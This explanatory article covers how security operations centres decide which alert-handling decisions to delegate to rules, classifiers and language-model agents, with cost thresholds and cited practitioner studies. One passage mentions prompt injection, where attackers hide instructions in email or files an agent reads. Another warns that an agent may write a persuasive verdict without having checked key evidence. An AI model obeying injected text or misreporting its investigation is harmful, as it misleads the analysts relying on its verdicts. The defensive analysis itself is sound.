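# How security teams decide when to trust automated decisions

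## What security teams automate and what trust in it means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that something may be an attack. Tools produce far more alerts than analysts can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. So teams let software close alerts, quarantine email, lock accounts and cut machines off the network. Delegation here means giving a system authority to make a named decision under stated limits. Someone has to choose those decisions and limits, and later judge whether they chose well.

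### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Lisbon at 9:00 and from Warsaw at 9:40. The cities are roughly 2,750 km apart, so one person would have had to travel at more than 4,000 km/h. Security teams call this impossible travel, and it often means a second person is using the account.

The first decision is whether to raise an alert, and software makes it alone because nobody reads every sign-in. The security software company Elastic wrote a typical fixed rule, *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026), for Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Every 30 minutes, the rule searches the last 90 minutes of successful sign-ins. It raises an alert when one user signs in from places at least 500 km apart and the trip between them would require a speed of at least 800 km/h. Sign-ins from Lisbon and Warsaw within those 90 minutes would meet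 both conditions.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is benign, malicious or in need of investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden attacks and do forensics. The tier 1 analyst first looks for an innocent explanation. The employee may use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic out through a server in another country. Her mobile carrier may route its traffic through a foreign hub, or she may work on a virtual desktop in a cloud provider's data centre.

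If none of these fits, a tier 2 analyst investigates. Elastic recommends comparing the browser, operating system and network owner of the two sign-ins. A connection from a hosting company's rented server is a strong warning because employees rarely sign in that way. The analyst then checks what the account did afterwards, such as registering a new phone number or allowing an outside application to read mail, and asks the employee whether both sign-ins were hers. Finally, the analyst gives a verdict of benign, malicious or uncertain and estimates how far any intruder got.

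The last decision is containment, an action that stops an attack from spreading. For this alert, an analyst or a script the team wrote in advance revokes the tokens that keep the user signed in, forces a new login and resets the password. These steps may not be enough, because permission the intruder granted to an outside application remains after a password reset. Containment therefore depends on a thorough investigation. If the verdict is wrong, the same steps lock an innocent employee out of her work.

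### Three generations of automation

Fixed rules and playbooks came first. A playbook is a set of if-then steps that software executes when an alert arrives. For example, if the second address is not on the company's VPN list, the software revokes the tokens and opens a ticket. Anyone who can read a rule can work out what it will do. At the end of Elastic's 90-minute window, for instance, the speed threshold requires a distance of 1,200 km, so the 500 km minimum matters only for sign-ins less than 37.5 minutes apart. An intruder who waits two hours gets past the rule, and so does one who rents a server in the victim's own city. A reader can also work out the rule's odd cases. When the first sign-ins from two regions fall less than a minute apart, the query computes a window of zero minutes, assigns no speed and raises no alert. But nobody can predict from the rule what traffic it will receive,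 such as how many employees will start using a VPN server in Warsaw next month.

Machine-learning classifiers, the second generation, learn their criteria from past data. Microsoft says its "atypical travel" detection learns a new user's behavior over their first 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner, and ignores VPNs and locations that colleagues regularly use. A related detector groups a user's activity in each country into a "visit". *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a Microsoft blog post, explains that the detector labels each visit normal or suspicious based on the user's learned profile and signals such as a registered device. If both visits look normal, the detector suppresses the alert.

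The same pair of sign-ins can therefore produce an alert for one employee but not for her colleague. It can also produce an alert this month but not the next, because the profile changes with each new activity. This makes it impractical to predict a single verdict, so a team has to measure error rates over many cases. Microsoft reports that suppressing VPN traffic, removing failed logins and making other changes cut false positives by almost 75%, but its post doesn't give the number of real attacks that the same changes hid. Ignoring places where colleagues work makes an intruder who connects from a branch office's city look less unusual.

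The third generation consists of language-model agents. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as log searches, and has some freedom to choose its next step based on the last result. (Analysts also question language models directly, but then they run the investigation themselves.) An agent investigating the Lisbon–Warsaw alert might check the device, then the audit log, then the employee's calendar on one run, but stop after the device on another.

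Microsoft's Identity Risk Management Agent, a preview product, is an example of limited automation. According to Microsoft, it examines up to 100 risky users per run, summarizes why each is risky and recommends a remedy, which an administrator must approve. The company warns that the summaries may be incomplete or incorrect. Administrators can also give the agent standing instructions in chat, which it stores and applies to later recommendations, so its advice can change without a software update.

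A classifier is unpredictable mostly in its verdict, while an agent is also unpredictable in the evidence it uses to reach one. An agent can write a fluent account of why a sign-in was harmless without ever having opened the audit log, and a reader may not notice the gap. Agents also don't replace the earlier generations of automation. Microsoft's agent starts from users whom earlier detections have already marked as at risk, so an attack that those detections missed never reaches it.

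### Counting the errors

Two kinds of error matter: false alarms, which are benign events judged malicious, and misses, which are malicious events judged benign. If 50 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, a detector that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 500 benign alerts produces 5 misses and 500 false alarms.

| | Real attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: malicious | 45 | 500 | 545 |
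| Verdict: benign | 5 | 9,450 | 9,455 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious events that the detector catches, which here is 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, which is 45 of 545, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious, which is 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, just under 95%. A detector that labeled every alert benign would score 99.5% but detect no attacks.

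The two verdicts also deserve very different treatment. Locking an account on every malicious verdict would lock out about 11 innocent users for each attacker. If a team closed every alert with a benign verdict unread, it would miss five attacks in 9,455 closures, or about one in 1,900. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those five attacks could do, which the error rates do not measure.

The detector's low precision comes mostly from the base rate. It flags only about 5% of benign alerts, but at a base rate of 0.5% there are 199 benign alerts for each real attack. Even that base rate is generous. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, measured alerts in a working SOC. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the study found that only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that base rate, with the same recall and false positive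 rate, the detector would be right about once in 560 malicious verdicts. To be right half the time, it would have to flag fewer than one benign alert in 10,000. The 0.01% figure comes from one organisation and others will differ, but the base rate would have to be much higher for most of the detector's malicious verdicts to be correct.

Teams can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If Elastic's rule required 2,000 km instead of 500, analysts would see fewer false alarms but miss more intruders. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in a SOC, found a similar tension. Rules that match a generalised characteristic, which their writers believe will catch more attacks, significantly increase analysts' workload, as do rules that detect a proxy for the attack. Impossible travel is also a proxy, because it uses location to judge identity, though the study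 did not test sign-in rules. The study also found that better-designed rules could reduce a SOC's workload and keep coverage, so teams do not always have to make this trade.

"False alarm" also covers some alerts in which the tool worked correctly. When an employee's VPN sets off Elastic's rule, the rule has matched what its writers specified, but the event is benign. Published false-alarm rates vary partly because studies count such cases differently. Mohsin and colleagues give "up to 99%" in one place and "as much as 80%" in another.

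### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Error rates describe how a system performs, not whether people use it sensibly. The standard vocabulary for discussing how people use automation comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In a SOC, trust is a person's expectation that a system will decide well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person believes about it. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task.

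An analyst's trust in a tool influences how much she relies on it but doesn't determine it. An analyst with 300 alerts waiting may accept verdicts she doubts because she has no time to check them. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts under a constant stream of poor alerts who skim by severity, suppress whole categories and rely too heavily on the tools' severity scores. An analyst may also think well of a system but not use it, because starting it takes longer than doing the job by hand. A survey of how much analysts trust a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

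Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when the system is not good enough to justify it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that would have improved the decision. Lee and See use the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of over-reliance. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

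Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe it as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Lee and See add two refinements that are important in a SOC, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An analyst who trusts a detector with 50% precision about as much as one with 95% has poor resolution, even if her average level of trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system. In the example above, calibrated trust is very high for the detector's benign verdicts and low for its malicious ones, although both come from the same software. A question about whether someone trusts the detector therefore needs to specify the verdict and the kind of alert.

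Two biases lead people to rely on automation more or less than the evidence supports. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, despite contrary evidence. An analyst shows this bias by locking an account on a malicious verdict minutes after the employee has explained the sign-in by phone, or by overlooking an odd sign-in because no tool raised an alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Some experiments have found the opposite, a preference for the algorithm's advice. Both biases can develop in a SOC, where analysts learn to dismiss a detector that is right once in twelve times and stop checking one that has closed thousands of alerts correctly. Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a sign of bias,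 since the machine may be right more often than the person.

### Stages and levels

"Automated" can mean that software does part or all of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a designer can automate independently: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. The three systems described above map onto these stages as follows.

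| Stage | Elastic's fixed rule | Microsoft's learned travel detector | Microsoft's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Searches 90 minutes of sign-ins | Builds visits and user profiles | Reads sign-in logs, risk detections and audit logs |
| Analysis | Computes distance and speed | Labels each visit normal or suspicious | Writes findings and a risk summary |
| Decision | Raises an alert; an analyst decides the rest | Raises or suppresses an alert; an analyst decides the rest | Recommends a remedy; an administrator decides |
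| Action | Analyst or playbook | Analyst or playbook | Only after an administrator approves |

The degree of automation can vary within each stage, and the model uses an older ten-step scale to describe it. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the system proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Higher still, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it acts without regard to the person. Locking the Lisbon account could be at any of these levels while log gathering stayed fully automatic.

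The paper also warns that automation changes the work left to people as well as taking over part of it. An analyst who used to investigate sign-ins and now approves an agent's recommendations has a different job, which can go wrong in different ways.

A single scale wrongly suggests that more automation always means less human control. A system that locks an account at once and lets any analyst undo the lock with one click is highly automated, but analysts keep a good deal of control over the outcome. Mohsin and colleagues have proposed a shorter scale for SOCs, with five levels from manual to fully autonomous, in which the right level depends on the complexity and risk of each task. So far they have illustrated it with a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC, which shows how a team could apply the scale but not whether it would help a working team make better choices.

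## Choosing which decisions to hand over

A security team can give one automated system different levels of authority for different decisions. It might let the system quarantine malicious email without approval, isolate a laptop only after an analyst approves, and only make recommendations about administrator accounts. SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series*, a report by an industry-analyst firm, calls this "a portfolio of narrow delegation decisions". The report draws on interviews with 20 security leaders and practitioners and briefings from 23 vendors, so it rests more on opinion than on measured results, but its basic point holds. "Can we trust the AI?" is too broad a question to answer, because a system that recognises phishing very well may have no record of which server runs the payroll.

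SACR also lists what each grant of authority should specify: the incident and action, the evidence required, how sure the system must be, the scope, the accountable owner, the possible damage, how to undo the action and the system's record on similar actions. For the Lisbon–Warsaw alert, a grant might let the system lock an ordinary employee's account when two sign-ins imply impossible travel, neither address belongs to a known VPN and the second device is unregistered. The system could lock at most 20 accounts an hour. The identity team would own the decision and could reverse a lock within ten minutes. The grant would exclude administrators' accounts and every other action, including the password reset that would normally follow.

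### Six tests for an action

The harm from a wrong action depends on the target as much as on the action. Locking a trainee's account may waste an hour, while locking a surgeon's may prevent an operation. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, quote a security professional whose tool flagged a VIP for phishing because of bad training data, which "caused chaos". A rule that treats all accounts alike will eventually lock a VIP's account.

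How much harm a delay does depends on what an intruder can do in the meantime. Someone with a stolen password can read mail and grant access to outside applications within minutes, while a scan from a blocked address can wait until morning. Some delay comes from getting approval rather than from weighing the decision. According to SACR, a SOC can often identify a compromised account but has to find out which other team may disable it and what evidence that team wants. If this is what takes the time, agreeing on the approval in advance may save most of it, and a person can still make the decision.

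How easily a team can reverse an action depends partly on how it designs the action. An analyst can release a quarantined email with one click but may not be able to recover a deleted one. Reconnecting a server is also easy, but it doesn't restore the orders customers abandoned during the outage. So a team should consider what losses would remain after it reversed an action.

An action can affect many more systems than its name suggests. In SACR's example, revoking one cloud credential stops all the services that depend on it. Repetition can also widen an action's effect. A playbook that locks one account per alert could lock up to 3,000 accounts in a morning if a misconfigured VPN raises that many alerts, which is why the grant above has an hourly limit.

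Some errors are also harder to notice than others. Employees who are wrongly locked out phone the help desk, but nobody reports an attack that the system closed as benign. The five attacks that the detector missed in the earlier example would look exactly like the other alerts it closed. Mistakes in closing alerts therefore stay hidden longest, even though closing alerts seems the mildest power to hand over, since it changes nothing on the network. A team that grants this power has to check the closed alerts for missed attacks.

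Finally, an attacker may be able to trigger the action on purpose. If several failed sign-ins lock an account, anyone with a list of usernames can lock out the staff. An attacker can also cause an outage by producing suspicious traffic if the system responds by isolating the server. Language-model agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent will read. Research on these attacks is limited. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 core studies of alert screening and found persistent gaps in adversarial robustness and in validation under working conditions.

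The table below shows how the tests apply to five common decisions. The entries are typical, but a hospital and a software company would fill in some cells differently.

| Decision | Cost if wrong | Cost of waiting | Undoing it | Who notices an error | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Nothing, or a full breach | The queue grows | Reopen it, if someone knows to | Usually nobody | Imitate harmless activity |
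| Quarantine an email | A late message | Someone may open it | Release the message | Sender or recipient, sometimes | Make a partner's mail look malicious |
| Lock an ordinary account | Hours of lost work | The intruder reads mail and adds access | Unlock it | The employee, quickly | Fail sign-ins deliberately |
| Isolate a production server | An outage for its users | The intruder spreads or encrypts data | Reconnect it and repair interrupted work | Users, quickly | Cause the outage on purpose |
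| Revoke an administrator's access | Loss of someone who could fix the problem | The intruder controls many systems | Restore it through another administrator | The administrator, quickly | Slow the defenders down |

Email quarantine does well on most of the tests, and SACR describes it as a common starting point for that reason. The tests don't settle whether to automate the isolation of a production server, because a mistaken isolation can do a lot of harm and so can a delayed one.

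### How sure is sure enough

A little arithmetic helps with the conflict. Let p be the probability that an alert is real. Let C_a be the cost of acting on a benign event and C_m the cost of ignoring a real one, with both costs measured against the right decision. If the team acts, it pays C_a whenever the event is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_a. If it ignores the alert, its expected cost is p × C_m. Acting is cheaper when

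(1 − p) × C_a < p × C_m

and moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > C_a / (C_a + C_m).

Suppose locking an innocent employee's account costs $50 in lost work and help-desk time, and ignoring a real account takeover costs $20,000. These figures are illustrative, as are the costs and error rates in the examples below. The threshold is 50 / 20,050, or about 0.25%, so the team should lock the account if at least one in 400 such alerts is real.

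The detector described earlier shows why this may be reasonable. Its 545 malicious verdicts included 45 real attacks, so locking all 545 accounts would lock out about eleven innocent people for each intruder. That is a poor record by most standards, but the wrongful locks would cost $25,000, and locking the accounts would avoid $900,000 in losses.

A lower base rate reverses the answer. At the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured, only about 0.18% of the same detector's malicious verdicts would be correct, which is below the threshold. The team would then pay nearly $28,000 in wrongful locks for each $20,000 takeover it prevented. The software, the action and the costs are unchanged, so a team can't use a vendor's results at another organisation to decide whether to grant this authority.

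### When a person can check first

Most teams have a third option, which is to ask an analyst. Take an alert on a production server. Isolating a benign server costs $100,000 in lost business, and ignoring a real attack costs $400,000. Asking an analyst costs $50 in labour, and if the attack is real, it does $60,000 of damage during the wait. The analyst is wrong 10% of the time either way, clearing one real attack in ten and isolating one benign server in ten. (A team would have to measure how often its own analysts err.)

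The expected costs are then:

- ignore the alert: $400,000 × p
- isolate at once: $100,000 × (1 − p)
- review first: $50 + $10,000 × (1 − p) + $94,000 × p

The $10,000 is the expected cost of the analyst's 10% chance of isolating a benign server. The $94,000 combines a 90% chance of a $60,000 loss from the wait with a 10% chance of missing the attack and losing the full $400,000, which includes the early damage. The expected cost of review simplifies to $10,050 + $84,000 × p.

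| Probability the alert is real | Ignore | Review first | Isolate at once | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | $10,890 | $99,000 | Ignore |
| 10% | $40,000 | $18,450 | $90,000 | Review |
| 20% | $80,000 | $26,850 | $80,000 | Review |
| 40% | $160,000 | $43,650 | $60,000 | Review |
| 60% | $240,000 | $60,450 | $40,000 | Isolate |

Each exact boundary is the point where two options cost the same. Review becomes cheaper than ignoring at 10,050 / 316,000, or about 3%, and isolating at once becomes cheaper than review at 89,950 / 184,000, or about 49%. Without an analyst, the team would have to switch from ignoring to isolating at 20%. A review also saves the most at that point, about $53,000 per alert compared with the cheaper of those two options.

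Review isn't always worth $50, even when $400,000 is at stake, because labour is a tiny part of its cost. At low probabilities, nearly all of the cost comes from the analyst wrongly isolating one benign server in ten, at $100,000 each. If the analyst wrongly isolated only 1% of benign servers, review would be cheaper than ignoring from about 0.3% upwards. The upper boundary depends much more on the wait. If an attacker did $200,000 of damage before the analyst answered, review would be the cheapest option only between about 5% and 29%. If the damage exceeded roughly $355,000, review would never be the cheapest.

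The calculation also assumes that an analyst is available. In a SOC that already leaves most alerts unread, an analyst who spends an hour on this server has one less hour for other alerts, so $50 is too low an estimate of the cost.

### Where the arithmetic fails

All of this depends on p matching how often alerts are real. About 60 of every 100 alerts rated 60% should turn out to be real, but a score or a language model's stated confidence may not be that accurate. If only 25 of those 100 are real, the team will still isolate the server at once because 60% is above the boundary. The true expected cost of isolating it is $75,000, compared with about $31,000 for a review.

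Low thresholds are especially hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of some class of alerts are real, a team needs about 1,200 of them in a row that someone has confirmed were benign. Server isolation may come up only a few times a year, so its history is too short to test a probability.

The costs are also uncertain, often more so than the probability. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM report that put the average cost of a data breach at $4.88 million in 2024. Using that figure as C_m in the server example would lower the act-or-ignore threshold from 20% to 2%. Few ignored alerts lead to a breach of that size, so the figure is almost certainly too high, but nobody can say by how much. The threshold is therefore more useful for separating actions whose costs differ by a factor of a hundred than for deciding between 15% and 25%.

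Correlated errors do more damage. The analyst's 10% error rate is an average, and she may also misjudge the alerts that the software misjudges, especially if she reads the same logs or the software's own summary. If she misses half of the real attacks among these alerts, review is the cheapest option only between about 6% and 28%. A team that doesn't know this will keep sending her alerts at 40%, expecting to pay about $44,000 per alert but actually paying about $98,000.

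Errors can repeat across alerts too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that kept flagging a company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. If such a system had been allowed to isolate servers, it could have cut off every machine that ran the job. The harm would be more than the sum of the individual outages, because isolating one of two interchangeable servers may do almost no harm, while isolating both stops the service. A calculation made one alert at a time leaves this out, so a limit on how many servers the system may isolate in an hour is a better defence than a more accurate value of p.

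The calculation also becomes unreliable when an attacker can trigger the automated action, because p, the probability that an alert is real, then depends on the policy. Before a team automates account locks, one alert in 50 might be a real takeover. An attacker who discovers that failed sign-ins now lock accounts can trigger thousands of alerts that involve no takeover. A calculation based on the team's earlier data would still use one in 50 and so would still favor automatic locks.

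### The case for handing decisions over

One argument for automating decisions about alerts is that often nobody would otherwise make them. At the 4,484 alerts a day cited earlier, spending ten minutes on each would take about 750 hours, or the work of more than 90 analysts on eight-hour shifts. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a Dropzone AI survey which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. Dropzone sells AI agents that investigate alerts, and the article gives no sample size, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the general finding is consistent with other accounts. A system that misses one attack in ten is worse than a careful analyst who misses one in twenty, but it is much better than leaving the alerts unexamined.

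More hiring is unlikely to close the gap soon. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) cites figures showing that 67% of organisations are short of security staff and that 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years.

Attack speed is a separate argument for automation. Casoria and colleagues also cite CrowdStrike, a vendor of detection and response products, which put the average breakout time in 2024 at 48 minutes. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. If an alert waits an hour in the queue, an intruder moving at the average speed has already reached another machine, and some get there much sooner. In the server example, a faster attacker does more damage during the wait, which shrinks the range in which human review is worthwhile.

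These two arguments support handing over different decisions. Alert volume is a reason to let software sort and close the thousands of routine alerts where each decision matters little, while the need for speed is a reason to let it contain a few severe attacks. A backlog of harmless alerts doesn't justify automating server isolation. Speed alone doesn't favour AI over a fixed rule either, because a rule can lock an account just as fast. SACR recommends fixed logic for repeatable containment, which it considers safer and cheaper, and language models only for cases that need interpretation.

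In repeated simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, Casoria and colleagues found that most configurations of language models in security operations centres (SOCs) lost money. Much of the possible saving depended on removing the human check. When uncertainty was low, a SOC could justify investing about 10% of its baseline operating costs in the most accurate models. Full autonomy raised that figure to 80–90%, while eliminating the cost of redoing the models' mistakes raised it only to 20%. A team that reviews every output may therefore gain little from the system. But the simulation assumes that the quality of the finished work stays at the human level, and it excludes carrying out containment. It therefore omits the cost of breaches that unchecked errors let through, although preventing those breaches is the main reason for human review.

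### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-teamers (who attack systems to test their defences) and six managers or chief information security officers (CISOs). Each participant listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

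Participants were most willing to hand over language tasks. They rated writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) as both valuable and feasible. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic report writing at the time of the interview and later put it into production. Many participants also used models to explain logs from unfamiliar devices or write database queries. Among a few more ambitious uses, one SOC built an application to analyse more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters, and its analyst was pleasantly surprised by the results.

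Most participants refused to give models the core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red-teamer said. They were more divided on triage. They considered a triage tool feasible and useful, particularly one that compared each alert with past cases, but most wanted it to assist rather than decide. Nobody reported having such a tool. One analyst who had tried using a language model for triage found its answers too generic for his customers' systems.

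This division mostly agrees with the six tests. A bad sentence in a report is easy to fix, and the person who signs the report can catch it, whereas a missed attack is harmful and may go unnoticed. About half of the participants blamed poor output on missing context rather than the model itself, which suggests that some refusals stem from a SOC's data and could change. But Thurner and colleagues warn that the participants, who are experts in security and not in machine learning, may have misjudged the causes.

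Analysts disagreed about automatic account locking. One considered automated response too risky to be feasible. Another thought delay was the greater danger and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," because an administrator could unlock it the next day. They could both be right, because the threshold for locking depends on what a mistaken lock costs. If a real takeover would lose $20,000 and a mistaken lock costs $50, locking is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover reaches about 0.25%. If the lock lasts until the next day and loses $400 of work, the threshold rises to about 2%. If it stops a $5,000 piece of business, the threshold is 20%. The cautious analyst worked for a managed service, which watches other companies' systems, while the other worked in-house. A provider that locks out a customer's staff may also lose the customer. The two analysts may therefore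 have had different costs in mind, though the interviews don't establish that this explains their disagreement.

The CISOs in the study described automation as unavoidable at their alert volumes. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a language-model application for parts of incident response, including triage of the impossible-travel alert from the earlier example. The study doesn't report how often the application was right, so it doesn't show whether the company should have handed over part of this decision.

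### Over-reliance, reported and observed

Participants also rated five risks: invented output, bias, declining performance, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that an analyst would accept a benign verdict without checking and so miss an attack. They blamed fatigue, time pressure, inexperience and how persuasively models present wrong answers. One manager described how people might skip one review because the tool has worked so far, then skip another, until the model is making decisions that nobody decided to give it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check outputs themselves.

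Many experienced practitioners prefer models to err towards false alarms, with a person making the final check. The threshold formula supports this preference when a missed threat does far more harm than a wrong action. But the extra false alarms go into the same overloaded queue, so this approach only works if someone has time to read them.

These interviews are better evidence of what practitioners believe than of what happens in their SOCs. The researchers chose and explained the five risks, which may have made over-reliance seem more prominent. All the participants were volunteers who had used language models, most came from Western Europe, and ten came through the researchers' own contacts. Even in an anonymous interview, people may also overstate how carefully they check a model's work, which is the behaviour in question.

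Usage logs avoid some of these problems. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a managed security company, at operations centres in Ireland and Canada (CSIRO, 2025). Three researchers sorted the queries by task and agreed closely on a shared sample. About 31% of queries were about commands, usually what a command did; 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

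Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to keep the decision for themselves. That fits what Thurner's participants said, but the analysts in Singh's study may simply have had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the details of the case. It couldn't reach the company's systems or the internet, and the rules forbade analysts to enter confidential data. Analysts might ask very different questions of an agent that can read the logs.

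Use was also uneven. One analyst wrote about 17% of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The ranking of the two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users. A bigger limitation is that the study has no data on the accuracy of GPT-4's answers, what analysts did after asking, the speed of the investigations or the quality of the final decisions.

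That matters because an analyst can delegate a decision without asking for one. Suppose she pastes in a long command, asks what it does, reads that it updates a printer driver, and closes the alert. Her query would count as a request for an explanation, but she used the answer to decide the case. If the answer was wrong and she didn't check it, the model in effect made the decision, though nobody had authorized it to or limited what it could decide. Neither the 4% figure nor the practitioners' stated refusals would reveal this. To know what it has delegated, a team has to look at which outputs determine its verdicts, as well as which actions the software is allowed to take.

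People posting on security forums show the same caution about formal authority. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, coded 892 posts about language models from three security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters mostly described using the models for decision support. Fewer described triage with a human in the loop, and very few described giving models full autonomy to stop an attack. Posters reported real time savings but complained about unreliable output and having to check it. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's job, and 863 of the posts came from a single forum.

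Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals, 68% of whom said their organisations used AI. Threat detection and triage was the most common use, at 82%, while 37% named automated ticketing and response. That category could include anything from opening a ticket to locking an account, so we can't tell from the 37% how many systems could do more than open tickets. Only 19% reported a high degree of trust in AI recommendations. "I trust it for correlation, not for action," one respondent wrote. Boughton and Reid recruited mainly through LinkedIn and their own network and didn't define "AI" in the questionnaire, so these percentages describe only the respondents.

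A survey by the vendor Dropzone found more interest in autonomy. ITPro reports that 39% of respondents had AI in full production, 23% wanted a system that could investigate end to end on its own, and 22% wanted the same with human approval. Yet a Dropzone executive told ITPro that the company runs its own agents in read-only mode, where they gather evidence but can't change anything. This prevents wrongful locks and outages, but analysts can still miss an attack if they close alerts based on the agents' findings.

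### Safeguards that exist only on paper

How safely a team can hand over a decision depends on the controls it actually uses, and Thurner and colleagues found a wide gap between the controls participants recommended and those they used. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported using it. Participants also proposed fine-tuning models by training them further on a SOC's own data, but none had done it, and several said they lacked the data or the skills. Many recommended hosting models on their own machines to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs.

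Human review was more common. Most participants emphasised checking output before it takes effect. Some said this was standing practice, but a few admitted skipping it. Others wanted the output to include reasons and sources that an analyst could check. Two participants doubted that this would help, because citations can be unreliable and a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

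The gap affects the calculation. If the 10% error rate in the server example assumes a model that can see the backup schedule and an analyst who reads the logs herself, the result applies only to a team that has both. A team should therefore decide what authority to grant based on the controls it has today, not those it plans to add. A written policy is weak evidence that a control exists. One CISO told Thurner and colleagues that employees had forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

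## Placing the human before, during or after the decision

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed relied on a person to check the software's output. Researchers mostly agree that someone should, and Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. A team still has to decide whether that person approves an action before the system takes it, can cancel it while it is pending, or reviews it afterwards.

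### Approval, veto and later review

Suppose the system proposes to lock the account in the Lisbon–Warsaw alert.

| Placement | What the analyst sees | Time she has | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | A proposed lock and the reason for it | Until she answers or the request expires | The account stays open |
| Veto window | The same proposal with a deadline | Minutes | The system locks the account |
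| Review afterwards | A completed lock, often with the employee's complaint | Hours or days | The lock stands |

Approval protects against wrongful locks, but an intruder keeps working while the request waits. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes an approval setting in Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers. Proposed actions wait on a "pending" tab for up to seven days, after which the software treats them as rejected. With the average breakout time of 48 minutes, an intruder would have moved beyond the first machine long before then. Microsoft also requires approval before its automated email investigations delete a suspicious message or turn off forwarding to an outside address. Approval can also fail in the opposite way, when an analyst answers promptly but approves everything.

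A veto window reverses the default, so a lock goes ahead unless an analyst cancels it. Suppose that during the day analysts open 60% of the notices within a ten-minute window and recognise 80% of the mistaken locks they see. They will stop 48% of the mistaken locks. If they open only 10% of the notices at night, they will stop 8%. Day or night, a real intruder gets ten extra minutes before the lock takes effect. Unless the software records who opened each notice, the team can't tell a lock that an analyst accepted from one that nobody saw.

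There is little research on how well veto windows work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of systems that automate a whole analysis and found that the studies tested only recommendations and approvals.

Reviewing decisions afterwards suits actions that a team can easily undo. Under Defender's full automation, which Microsoft recommends and makes the default for newer customers, analysts can see completed actions in a history tab and reverse them. By then the reviewer may have better evidence, because an employee has phoned or the attack has continued. But the action has already happened, so a busy team can put the review off indefinitely. Delay is most dangerous when the automation closes alerts, because nobody reports the ones it closed wrongly.

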